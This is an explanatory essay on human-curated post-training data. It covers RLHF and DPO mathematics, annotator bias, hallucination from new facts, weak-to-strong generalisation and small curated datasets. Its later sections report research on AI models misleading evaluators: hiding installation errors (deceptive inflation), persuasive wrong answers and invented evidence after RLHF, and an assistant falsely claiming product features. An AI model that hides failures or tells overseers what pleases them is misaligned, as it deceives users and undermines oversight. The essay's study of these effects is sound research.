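# Human-curated training data for language models: the biases it carries and whether it can scale

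## What people do when they write, label and check training data

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. They run it over a very large corpus, mostly web pages, and adjust its internal numbers until it gives high probability to the word that comes next. All later training is called post-training, and it shapes how the model answers questions, what it refuses and what tone it takes. Much of post-training depends on human curation, in which people called annotators write, select, label or check the examples. Most annotators are paid contractors, but some are volunteers or the researchers themselves.

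Developers took up human curation because prediction alone makes a poor assistant. *Instructions and Alignment*, a set of university lecture slides (O'Connor, 2025), reproduces two failures from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. In both, the model produced text that might plausibly come next on a web page instead of following the instruction. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued in English with text about the dog crossing the road.

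### From prediction to reward

OpenAI developed the training method that most later ones extend. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps.

Developers first trained models to imitate human answers. An annotator writes a good answer to a prompt, and the two together are called a demonstration. The model then learns to predict the answer word by word, much as before, but Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers score only its predictions of the answer, so that it learns to produce answers and not questions. Imitation is limited because annotators can't demonstrate answers they are unable to write, and demonstrations don't show which answers to avoid.

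Preference pairs supply some of what is missing. The model writes two or more answers to one prompt, and an annotator marks which is better. Developers use these labels to fit a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the reward r. To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

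P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal rewards, the probability that an annotator chooses A is one half. If 70 of 100 annotators choose A over B, the formula gives a reward gap equal to the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. A split of 90 to 10 would give a gap of about 2.20. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

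The formula contains only the difference between rewards, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 3 does not by itself mean that an answer is good. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the scores until the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0. The gap also doesn't distinguish a close call from a disagreement between annotators. It could be 0.85 because every annotator found the pair nearly a toss-up, or because 70 of them firmly preferred A and 30 just as firmly preferred B.

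In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. No annotator reads these answers. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ran through 256,000 of them, on about 31,000 prompts. Developers hold the process back with a penalty on drifting away from the model they started with:

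maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted to, and without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a handful of high-scoring replies.

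In theory, this objective has an exact solution. The ideal model multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose A and B start out equally likely, and their rewards reflect the annotators' 70-to-30 split. With β at 1, A ends up 2.3 times as likely as B, which matches that split. With β at 0.1, A ends up almost 4,800 times as likely. Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02. Real training stops well short of the ideal, so these ratios show only the direction of the effect, which is that a moderate preference among annotators can become near-uniform behaviour in the model.

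Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shortcut to the same destination. Rafailov and colleagues took the exact solution and solved it for the reward:

r = β × log(new probability of the answer / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The extra term is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the term cancels in that difference. This leaves a formula for the annotators' choices that contains only the language model's own probabilities, so developers can fit the model directly to the preference pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, and the update is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and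 colleagues found that the model could degenerate in a simpler version without this weighting. DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue, in tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

DPO changes little about human curation. It trains the model on the annotators' preference pairs without a separate reward model, so any flaws in the pairs remain. Verifiable rewards, which Lambert describes as the newest kind of post-training, are a larger change. They replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as a known numerical answer, on tasks where such a check exists.

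### Writing, ranking and inspecting

An annotator may write, rank or inspect, and these jobs call for different knowledge.

People can only write demonstrations of tasks they are able to do. Careful instructions would not enable someone who doesn't know Igbo to write prompts and answers in it, for example. The Aya dataset, one of the larger efforts of this kind, therefore relied on fluent speakers. According to O'Connor's slides, 3,000 of them wrote some 204,000 prompts and answers in 65 languages, including Igbo.

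Lambert calls it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one, and Rafailov and colleagues remark that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. This is a large part of why preference data caught on. But Lambert also points out that the chosen answer is often just better than the alternatives on the screen, not correct. An annotator can correctly rank two wrong answers, and the label will look exactly like a label on two right ones.

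Inspection means reading a finished example and deciding whether it stays in the dataset. In a small case from O'Connor's slides, researchers gathered harmful questions, had a language model write safe replies, and read the replies to confirm that they were safe and appropriate before adding them to the training set. The inspectors had to know what a safe reply looks like, and they also needed some idea of what a model would learn from a few hundred such replies. A doctor checking medical answers may know a lot about medicine but nothing about how training on those answers would affect a model.

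Outsiders also can't easily see how developers check their data. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveyed what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba had published about six families of models. He found most developers fairly open about the form of their preference labelling and how they used the data, but not about how they filtered it.

### The annotators behind InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues described their annotators in unusual detail. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. The researchers also graded candidates' replies to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked for which topics and cultural groups the candidates felt able to recognise sensitive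 speech. They aimed for 75% agreement with their own labels and a writing score of 6, but treated both as soft cutoffs and used their judgement to decide whom to hire.

A test like this favours people whose judgments already match the researchers'. It did not measure knowledge of medicine, law or programming. The researchers generally told annotators to skip comparisons that needed expertise they lacked, and some annotators used a translation service for simple prompts in foreign languages. Of the 19 annotators who answered a voluntary survey, about nine in ten had a bachelor's or master's degree and none had a doctorate.

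| Step | Training prompts | What the annotators did |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | Wrote an answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | Ranked 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Nothing |

The number of demonstrations overstates how much people wrote. Annotators wrote most of the prompts themselves, often as one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made multiple training items from a single instruction by shuffling the examples. Annotators' answers to these prompts averaged 38 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Ranking produces many comparisons from each prompt, since four ranked answers contain 6 pairs and nine contain 36, so 33,000 prompts yielded several hundred thousand comparisons.

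The researchers judged the models by which answers annotators preferred, and by that measure the training worked. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

The annotators agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, give or take 1.5 points. That is less impressive than it sounds, since chance agreement would be about 50% if nobody declared ties, but it is close to the 73% agreement among researchers in earlier work on summaries. Agreement rates are easy to confuse with vote splits. If every comparison split annotators 70 to 30, two of them picked at random would agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An agreement rate of 73% corresponds to a typical split of roughly 84 to 16.

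Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group of labelers who took no screening test and produced no training data. These labelers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened group did, so screening evidently did not make labelers more consistent here. Even high agreement would not show that the labels were correct, since labelers can share a mistake.

According to Lambert, models now write most demonstrations, while leading developers still value human preference data highly and otherwise use people mainly to write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Chalkidis found that recent reports disclose little about who the annotators are, which is one reason to still use a paper from 2022.

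### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

An annotator who misreads a sentence or clicks the wrong button makes a random error. Other annotators make different errors, so collecting more labels averages the errors out. If each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 11 votes is right about 92% of the time.

When annotators share a bias, however, collecting more labels can make the majority vote less accurate. Suppose that confident, smoothly written wrong answers persuade 60% of annotators. A single annotator then has a 40% chance of being right, while the majority vote of 11 annotators has about a 25% chance and that of 101 has about 2%.

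The same arithmetic applies when only one annotator labels each pair, as happened with most of InstructGPT's comparisons to save money. The averaging then happens inside the reward model, across thousands of different pairs. Slips of attention don't correlate with any feature of the text, so the reward model learns little from them. But if annotators share a preference for long answers, their labels will correlate with length, and the reward model will learn that preference. Lambert lists length among the known biases of preference data, along with formatting, flattery of the user's opinions and undue weight on how an answer begins. He considers length and formatting easier to detect and correct than the other two.

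InstructGPT may be an example of how instructions can give annotators a shared bias. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict it accurately and listed the factors involved, instead of saying that the pumpkin explodes. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that annotators favoured answers that hedged because their instructions told them to reward epistemic humility, and that the reward model learned this preference. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, hiring 400 annotators instead of 40 would not have fixed the problem, because all of them would have read the same instructions. Checking the agreement rate would not have detected it either, because a shared preference for hedging raises agreement.

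The rest of the case for or against human curation depends on two questions. The first is what systematic bias people introduce when they write, rank and inspect the data, and whether anything prevents it. The second is whether people can keep up with post-training datasets, which have grown far beyond what 40 people could read.

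## The view that human knowledge sets the limit

A label can carry only the information that its annotator has. Labels reward right answers only when annotators can recognize them. Otherwise, annotators go by something else, such as how fluent or confident the answer sounds, and training then rewards that. An annotator who has no idea still has to write or choose something, so ignorance adds bias to the data instead of leaving a gap.

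There are two arguments for this view, one about demonstrations and one about preference pairs. The first is more surprising because it applies even when every demonstration is true.

### How a true answer can teach guessing

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the argument in a 2023 talk that the technology site The Decoder reported. He described a pretrained model as a store of facts, and training on demonstrations as teaching the model how to use the store. For example, an annotator might write the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the answer "Sci-Fi". If the fact is already in the store, the model learns to answer questions with what it has stored. But if the annotator asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo", and that film is missing from the store, this correct answer trains the model to produce a film title with no basis for one.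 Many such examples together teach it to give a definite answer to every question.

An annotator can also lack knowledge that the model has stored. If the annotator then writes "I don't know", the model learns to withhold that knowledge. The Decoder's report links this kind of withholding to training on incorrect answers. Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) restates Schulman's argument at greater length and describes a case where the teacher is another model. Developers often train a small open model on the answers of a larger one. Where the larger model declined to answer, the small one may learn to decline too, even if it has stored the answer.

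Gao's 2021 post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* had already traced the problem to demonstrators who may know facts the model hasn't learned (behaviour cloning is another name for training on demonstrations). Such an annotator understands the subject but doesn't know what the model has learned. A historian could write flawless answers about Byzantine taxation and still train the model to guess, because she can't see which of those facts it picked up in pretraining. Hiring experts might make this worse, since an expert's answers probably contain more facts that the model lacks.

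Goldberg limited the argument to questions that a model must answer from memory, so it doesn't apply to summarising a supplied document or writing a story. Even with questions from memory, a model might only memorise "Solo" as the answer to that one question, which would do little harm. The harm comes when the model generalises from the example, and developers write demonstrations so that it will.

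The InstructGPT results don't test Goldberg's claim, although a reader commenting on his essay objected that they are evidence against it. The model trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than both the original GPT-3 and the models that went on to reinforcement learning. But Ouyang and colleagues measured this on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, and Goldberg had already excluded those tasks.

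### Training on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a direct test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions such as "Where is Paris located?" from a dataset built on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They checked which facts the model already knew by asking it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as Unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct, which was the case for about 36% of the questions.

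They then built training sets of equal size, all with true answers but with different shares of Unknown facts, and tested each trained model on questions it had not seen. After 50 passes through the data, by which time the model reproduced every training answer, a model trained only on Unknown facts answered 25.8% of the test questions correctly. A model trained on facts that the original model had sometimes got right reached 43.2%. Even on questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly, the model trained on Unknown facts scored only 55.8%, compared with 97.5% for the other.

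Most of the harm came late in training. The model picked up Known facts quickly and Unknown facts slowly, so when the researchers stopped at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned few of the Unknown ones. At that point, deleting the Unknown examples from a mixed training set made almost no difference. A simple regression sums up how accuracy changed as training went on:

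accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples)

If a training set is half Known and half Unknown, a model that has learned only the Known half should score about 40.6%. Once it has also learned the Unknown half, its predicted score falls to 36.4%, slightly below where it started.

This is good evidence that training on true answers can make a model less accurate, but it supports a narrower claim than Schulman's. Developers can avoid most of the harm by stopping training early or filtering out the Unknown facts. The experiment also measured accuracy, using wrong answers as a stand-in for hallucination, and a model may lose accuracy either because it has learned to guess or because new facts have interfered with what it already knew.

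*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) supports the second explanation. In its experiments, accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 93% within the first one or two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy stayed stable. The paper describes the loss as forgetting, which means the mismatch between what the annotator and the model know does real harm, but not by teaching the model to guess.

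*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) provides evidence for the habit of guessing. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises that line of work as showing that a trained model, when it can't answer a question, imitates the responses that accompanied unfamiliar examples in training. If annotators always gave those examples a definite answer, the model will give one too. The summary also reports that names a model has just learned become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Forgetting and guessing may both contribute, but these experiments don't establish how much each does.

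*Stick to What You Know* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same harm in long answers and in ordinary instruction data, and it compares two ways to reduce it. One replaces the annotator's answer with text that the original model generated, and the other removes claims the model is uncertain about. Both use the model's existing knowledge, instead of the annotator's, as the standard for a demonstration. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* offers the milder fix of adding a few known facts late in training.

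### Comparing answers that nobody can check

Schulman and Goldberg both concluded that developers need reinforcement learning. A model that generates its own answers and receives a score for each should learn that invented answers score poorly. Goldberg suggested a high score for a correct answer, a medium score for "I don't know" and a large penalty for a wrong answer.

The scheme only works if the scorer can recognise a wrong answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an admission of ignorance 0, and a wrong answer −3. Answering then has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance only when the chance of being right is above 75%. But if annotators catch just 30% of the wrong answers and score the others as correct, that threshold falls to 17%, and the model should still guess most of the time despite the penalty.

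Schulman said that human feedback captures "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that annotators may not have the information they need to verify a claim. Mitchell similarly writes in his doctoral dissertation that annotators often prefer the more eloquent answer to the more factual one.

An invented example shows what this does to a set of preference pairs. Each pair contains a correct answer and a confident wrong one. The annotator can check 30% of the pairs, and picks the correct answer in 95% of those. In the other 70%, the confident wrong answer wins 70% of the time. Overall, the correct answer wins

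0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.495

or 49.5% of the comparisons. With 10,000 labels, the margin of error on that figure is about one percentage point. With a million it is about a tenth of a point. The extra 990,000 labels would establish very precisely that the correct answer wins slightly less than half the time.

The average also combines two opposite effects. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer's reward is 2.94 higher than the wrong answer's on pairs the annotator can check, but 0.85 lower on pairs nobody can check. A reward model can often tell the two kinds of question apart, since a sum looks different from a request for an obscure legal precedent, so it can learn to favour correct answers on the first kind and wrong answers on the second. Reinforcement learning then exaggerates both preferences.

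Slightly better checking would improve the overall figure without solving this problem. If the annotator could check 31% of the pairs instead of 30%, the correct answer would win a majority, but the gap on the other 69% would still be −0.85.

This argument assumes that annotators prefer confident answers when they lack the knowledge to check them. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, argues that they generally do. He claims that annotators penalise refusals and admissions of doubt, which makes confident invention a structural result of training on human feedback. His argument is conceptual and includes no new measurements. InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin fits it poorly, since the annotators' instructions may have caused that hedging. Annotators' preferences when they can't check an answer may depend a good deal on what their employer has asked for, though a preference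 for hedging would also be a bias.

### When the annotator sees only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises the argument. In its set-up, a model carries out a task and the whole run has some true value, but the annotator sees only a record of the run, such as a log file. The annotator forms a belief about which runs might have produced the record and judges it by the average value of those runs, which we can call the apparent value. When annotators compare two runs, their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent values in place of true ones. If each run always produces the same record, unlimited comparisons reveal the apparent values exactly, apart from a constant. Reinforcement learning will therefore maximise apparent value.

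What follows from this needs only a little algebra. On average over a model's runs,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

where overestimation is the amount by which runs look better than they are, and underestimation the amount by which they look worse. Suppose training settles on a behaviour with a higher apparent value than the truly best behaviour, but a lower true value. The difference has to come from somewhere. Either the annotator now overestimates the model more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which they call overjustification. Their main theorem is that a behaviour which is best by the annotators' feedback, but not in truth, must show at least one of the two when compared with a truly best behaviour that the feedback ranks lower.

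One example from Lang and colleagues is a model that installs software for a user and can add a command that suppresses error messages. In a version with made-up values, a failed installation is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because the user then has no error message to help fix the problem. Not attempting the installation is worth 0. The annotator finds nothing about the installation in the log, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the model hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The apparent value is then −0.6, far better than the −5 for a visible error. Hiding the error would look worse than showing it only if the annotator put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%. In simulations with their own values, Lang and colleagues found that the trained model switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted.

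Overjustification is the less familiar failure, in which a model does the work but makes the result slightly worse to prove it. For example, some software prints nothing when it installs correctly. If the annotator suspects that an empty log means a skipped step, the model gets a higher rating by printing a long report that the user didn't want.

Lang and colleagues tried training that accounts for exactly what annotators can and can't see. With simulated annotators, the corrected method found the best behaviour in three of four cases where the ordinary method had failed, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because two outcomes left the same record, so comparing records couldn't show which one the annotator would prefer. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the model suppressed errors, so even unlimited feedback can't show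 how much the user minds the suppression. The correct values may still be recoverable in other cases, as they were in the example with the long report.

The mathematics assumes that the annotator doesn't know how the model tends to behave. An ideal reasoner who knew that exactly would make no error on average, even without seeing the log. No annotator knows this exactly, but suspicion still helps somewhat, because an annotator who expects hidden errors gives less reward for hiding them. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, which learns from the same choices. The examples involve hidden events, but Lang and colleagues point out that an annotator who sees everything without fully understanding it may miss a falsehood in the same way.

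### The human simulator

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, described a more general form of the problem in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In the report's example, a vault holds a diamond, and a powerful model predicts what the cameras inside will show. A thief could steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the cameras. The model might well represent the theft internally, since it needs to model events in the vault, but a person watching the screen would still see a diamond.

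Developers want to train a second system, which the report calls a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictive model's internal information. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer. At least two strategies fit all those cases perfectly. The reporter could translate what the model represents about the vault, or it could work out what a person watching the cameras would believe and give that answer. The report calls the second strategy the human simulator. The two strategies give different answers only when the camera footage misleads people, so no label that people can correctly provide favours one over the other.

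The problem gets worse when annotators also label cases they get wrong. Those labels distinguish the strategies, but the simulator matches them better. In the 49.5% example, a system that always chose the correct answer would agree with the annotator's labels 49.5% of the time. A system that always chose the annotator's more likely answer would agree 77.5% of the time (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.7). Training to match the labels will therefore favour the second system by 28 points.

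Lang and colleagues conclude that annotators with a partial view would need a way to query the model about what it has represented, and they note that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

### Experiments with real annotators

None of this shows that ordinary training makes models better at misleading people. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT, has this effect. They chose two tasks whose answers they could verify independently, so they could compare what was correct with what people approved.

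In the reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then chose one and argued for it. Thirty-five annotators hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, a model wrote a short program to solve a problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and collected judgements on the model's output before and after reinforcement learning, paying the annotators more for correct judgements.

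They trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward matched the annotators' verdicts nearly as well as the annotators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). All the results below come from people.

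| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Annotators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' outputs after training, but correctness barely improved in any of the three. After the model was trained on judgements of arguments, the annotators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The last column gives the false-positive rate, calculated only on questions where the model was wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't have come from a change in which questions it got wrong. Chance would give 50% when there are two possible answers, and after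 training people approved 65% to 70% of the wrong answers. That is close to the 70% in the invented example, although Wen and colleagues' annotators judged one output at a time instead of choosing between two.

The annotators put in at least as much effort after the model's training as before it. They used their full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the set-up, made more errors after the training, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

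On the reading task, both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the original's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. In one case the trained model produced economic statistics about open-access publishing, and an annotator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to notice. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs had more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so people found them harder to read and relied on their own tests, all of which the programs often passed. In one example the trained model's program passed 27% of the full test set and the original's passed 58%, yet only the original's failed the annotator's checks.

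Wen and colleagues also trained control models with a reward for actual correctness. These models got better at the tasks and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This is the best evidence that flaws in the reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of ignorance, though. The annotators had the passage and could run the program, so many of them would probably have found the right answer with more time. But time pressure isn't the whole explanation, because the reward model that produced the largest rise in error was trained on judgements from people who assessed arguments without a time limit. The models were small by current standards, with 7 billion parameters, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the annotators' skill. They did test one technical safeguard, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It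 worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, report a much larger effect in a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with some feature and can see only the prices. The assistant may have information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that it lacks it, or no information either way. After training for customer satisfaction, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature was present in 84.5% of the cases where it had no information, up from 20.9%, and in 67.9% of the cases where its information showed the feature was absent, up from 11.8%.

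Liang and colleagues estimated the model's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice version of the question, and compared these with its claims to the customer. They concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than less able to identify it. This fits the human simulator well, because the model has the information but gives the answer that will please the person asking.

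The experiment is weaker evidence about human annotators than its headline figures make it seem. Liang's group reused models trained in its own earlier project, where the feedback appears to have come from a language model playing the customer, not from people. A language model also sorted the assistant's claims into categories, though the researchers checked its judgements of misleading language against those of human volunteers. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the reward is based only on the sales pitch, but not how often the pitch would have misled real customers.

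### Can a student outdo its teacher?

If annotators' knowledge were a strict ceiling, no model could learn to do better than the labels it was trained on. This is false, and OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) is the best-known demonstration. Its experiments replaced the human with a small model. The researchers trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

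gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the larger model's score when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher would score 60% and recover none of the gap.

With a GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 as the student, simple training recovered about half the gap on standard language tasks. It recovered only about a tenth on predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer, which is what reward models are trained to do.

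The usual explanation is that the student gets most of its ability from pretraining rather than from the labels, which only need to indicate which ability to use. Gekhman and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about facts, that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. If so, labels from an annotator who is right 70% of the time may be enough to train a model that is right 90% of the time.

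Later theory gives conditions under which a student model outperforms its teacher. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A student that reproduces all its teacher's judgements therefore has no guaranteed gain. The paper also identifies the teacher's quality as a main limit, and advises against training for too long because the student begins to fit the teacher's mistakes. Gekhman and colleagues similarly found that Unknown facts harmed the model in the later passes over the training data.

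A student can learn to ignore its teacher's mistakes if they are unpredictable. Suppose annotators choose the correct answer 70% of the time, and their mistakes follow no pattern. Then "choose the correct answer" agrees with 70% of the labels, and no other rule agrees with more, so a student that finds this rule will tend to keep it. But the mistakes of the annotator with the uncheckable pairs do follow a pattern. A rule that reproduces them agrees with 77.5% of the labels, while "choose the correct answer" agrees with only 49.5%. A stronger student may be better at recovering what the annotator meant, but it is also better at finding the rule that reproduces the annotator's mistakes.

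The OpenAI researchers raised a related worry about their own experiments. Pretraining on human writing trains a model extensively to predict what people think and say, but much less to predict the errors of a smaller model. Human errors may therefore be easier to imitate than the errors in their tests, in which case the recovered gap overstates what human annotators could achieve. Wen and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their reading and programming models were able to improve, and did so when rewarded for correctness, but rewards based on human judgement mainly made their mistakes more persuasive.

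## The view that a small hand-checked set is enough

If a model gets most of its ability from pretraining, annotators may have much less to teach it than the size of modern datasets suggests. A pretrained model can already write in many styles, and post-training may only have to show it which one to use when responding to users. A thousand examples or fewer might be enough for that, and people could carefully write and check each one. Human curation would then not need to grow with post-training datasets.

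### From eighty texts to a thousand

An early result of this kind came from OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021). The researchers described how a model should behave on eight sensitive subjects, such as health, terrorism and political opinion. They then put together 80 question-and-answer texts of 40 to 340 words each. The set was about 120 kilobytes, compared with 570 gigabytes for GPT-3's pretraining text. They trained GPT-3 models of several sizes on it, and control models on a dataset of similar size and writing style.

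Three people rated each of 120 outputs per model size, from 1 to 5, for how well it matched the intended behaviour. The models trained on the 80 texts scored highest, and the effect grew with model size. Comparison with the control shows that these models had learned more than a tidy prose style. But the test had only 40 prompts, all on the same eight subjects, and the researchers revised the dataset in response to evaluations, so the scores may overstate how well the method works.

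In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to an assistant's general behaviour. They trained the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations, with no preference pairs and no reinforcement learning. They took 400 of the demonstrations from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves.

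LIMA used only top Stack Exchange answers with a score of at least 10. A filter then removed answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. The researchers chose the Reddit stories by hand, since jokes often get the most votes there. They wrote their own answers in a uniform tone, and many of these begin by acknowledging the question. The resulting set had varied prompts and a consistent style.

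Zhou and colleagues called the idea behind this the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (roughly, post-training) teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". For example, a pretrained model can continue a text as a forum quarrel, a sales page or a patient explanation, and under this hypothesis post-training mostly gets it to stick to the patient explanation.

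Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They preferred LIMA's answer, or saw no significant difference, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won 57% of its comparisons outright. LIMA also did better than a model that started from the same LLaMA model and was trained on 52,000 examples. The comparisons used systems from April 2023, but the results were striking for such a small training set.

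In tests with a smaller LLaMA model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve helpfulness, as graded by ChatGPT. Filtering the examples for quality and style raised the grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to the original 1,000 examples raised the share of excellent replies in live dialogue from 45% to 76%, though the researchers held only ten conversations with each version.

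*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a dominant view and cites evidence that training on demonstrations mainly shifts the probabilities of stylistic words. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that inserting a few such words, like "Sure", is enough to narrow a pretrained model's range of likely continuations to about that of a post-trained one. A narrower range doesn't show that the continuations are correct, since a model can be just as predictable when it is wrong.

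### Reasoning sets that models mostly wrote

In 2025 two groups applied the same idea to competition mathematics, where a well-written answer scores nothing unless it is correct. Both used reasoning traces, the written-out steps that lead to an answer.

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted items and any question that either of two smaller models could already solve. Claude sorted the questions by field, and a program sampled across fields, favouring long traces, until it had 1,000. People chose the sources, looked at samples and designed the filters, but Gemini wrote all the traces. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the 1,000 as correct. The researchers deliberately kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

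People played a larger part in building the dataset for *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Models narrowed tens of millions of problems to 817 hard ones. Some candidate solutions were official or came from human experts, and others came from models such as DeepSeek R1. The researchers kept the solutions with correct answers and studied them together to develop criteria for good reasoning. They then used rules and a language model to select the final solutions by those criteria.

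Both groups trained the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME):

| AIME 2024 accuracy | Muennighoff and colleagues | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
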